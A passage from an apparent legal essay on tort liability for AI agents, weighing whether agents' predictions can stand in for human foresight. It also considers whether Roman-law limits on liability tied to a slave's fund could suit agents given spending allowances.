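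Mukherjee and Chang suggest using the agent's behaviour as evidence about the humans behind it. They would treat its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care, then trace responsibility to developers, businesses and users. This could work well in the case of the letter. If the log shows that the agent marked the letter as relevant and then dropped it, the danger could have been discovered, and we can ask who built or configured the agent to drop such leads.

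But the developer did not itself foresee what the agent predicted. Treating the agent's prediction as the developer's would resemble pooling the knowledge of a company's employees, which the D.C. Circuit refused to do in SAIC's case. Again, one can ask, without pretending that the firm knew, whether a reasonable firm would have made sure that the agent's suspicions reached a person.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose law, including tort, is already adequate for AI and that legal changes should be rare and modest. These examples partly support his view, since courts can judge the human defendants' conduct, such as the firm's ten-second cap and the developer's training, by the ordinary rules of negligence. Those rules help less in deciding how much of its ability an agent must use, because judges developed them for people, who can't read 400 pages in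 a minute.

Roman law offers another way to deal with an actor that has abilities but no legal standing. Mukherjee and Chang describe how slaves, who were not legal persons, could do business with a fund that their master let them manage. The master was fully liable for any deal he had ordered, but for other deals connected with the fund he was liable only up to its value. A similar limit might suit an agent that a user has given a spending allowance, such as the one that agreed to a sponsorship in Davos, because a business can ask how large the allowance is before it signs. It would be a bad rule for the building firm, because the people under the ceiling never agreed to deal with the agent, and the harm it can do to them doesn't depend on the size of its budget.
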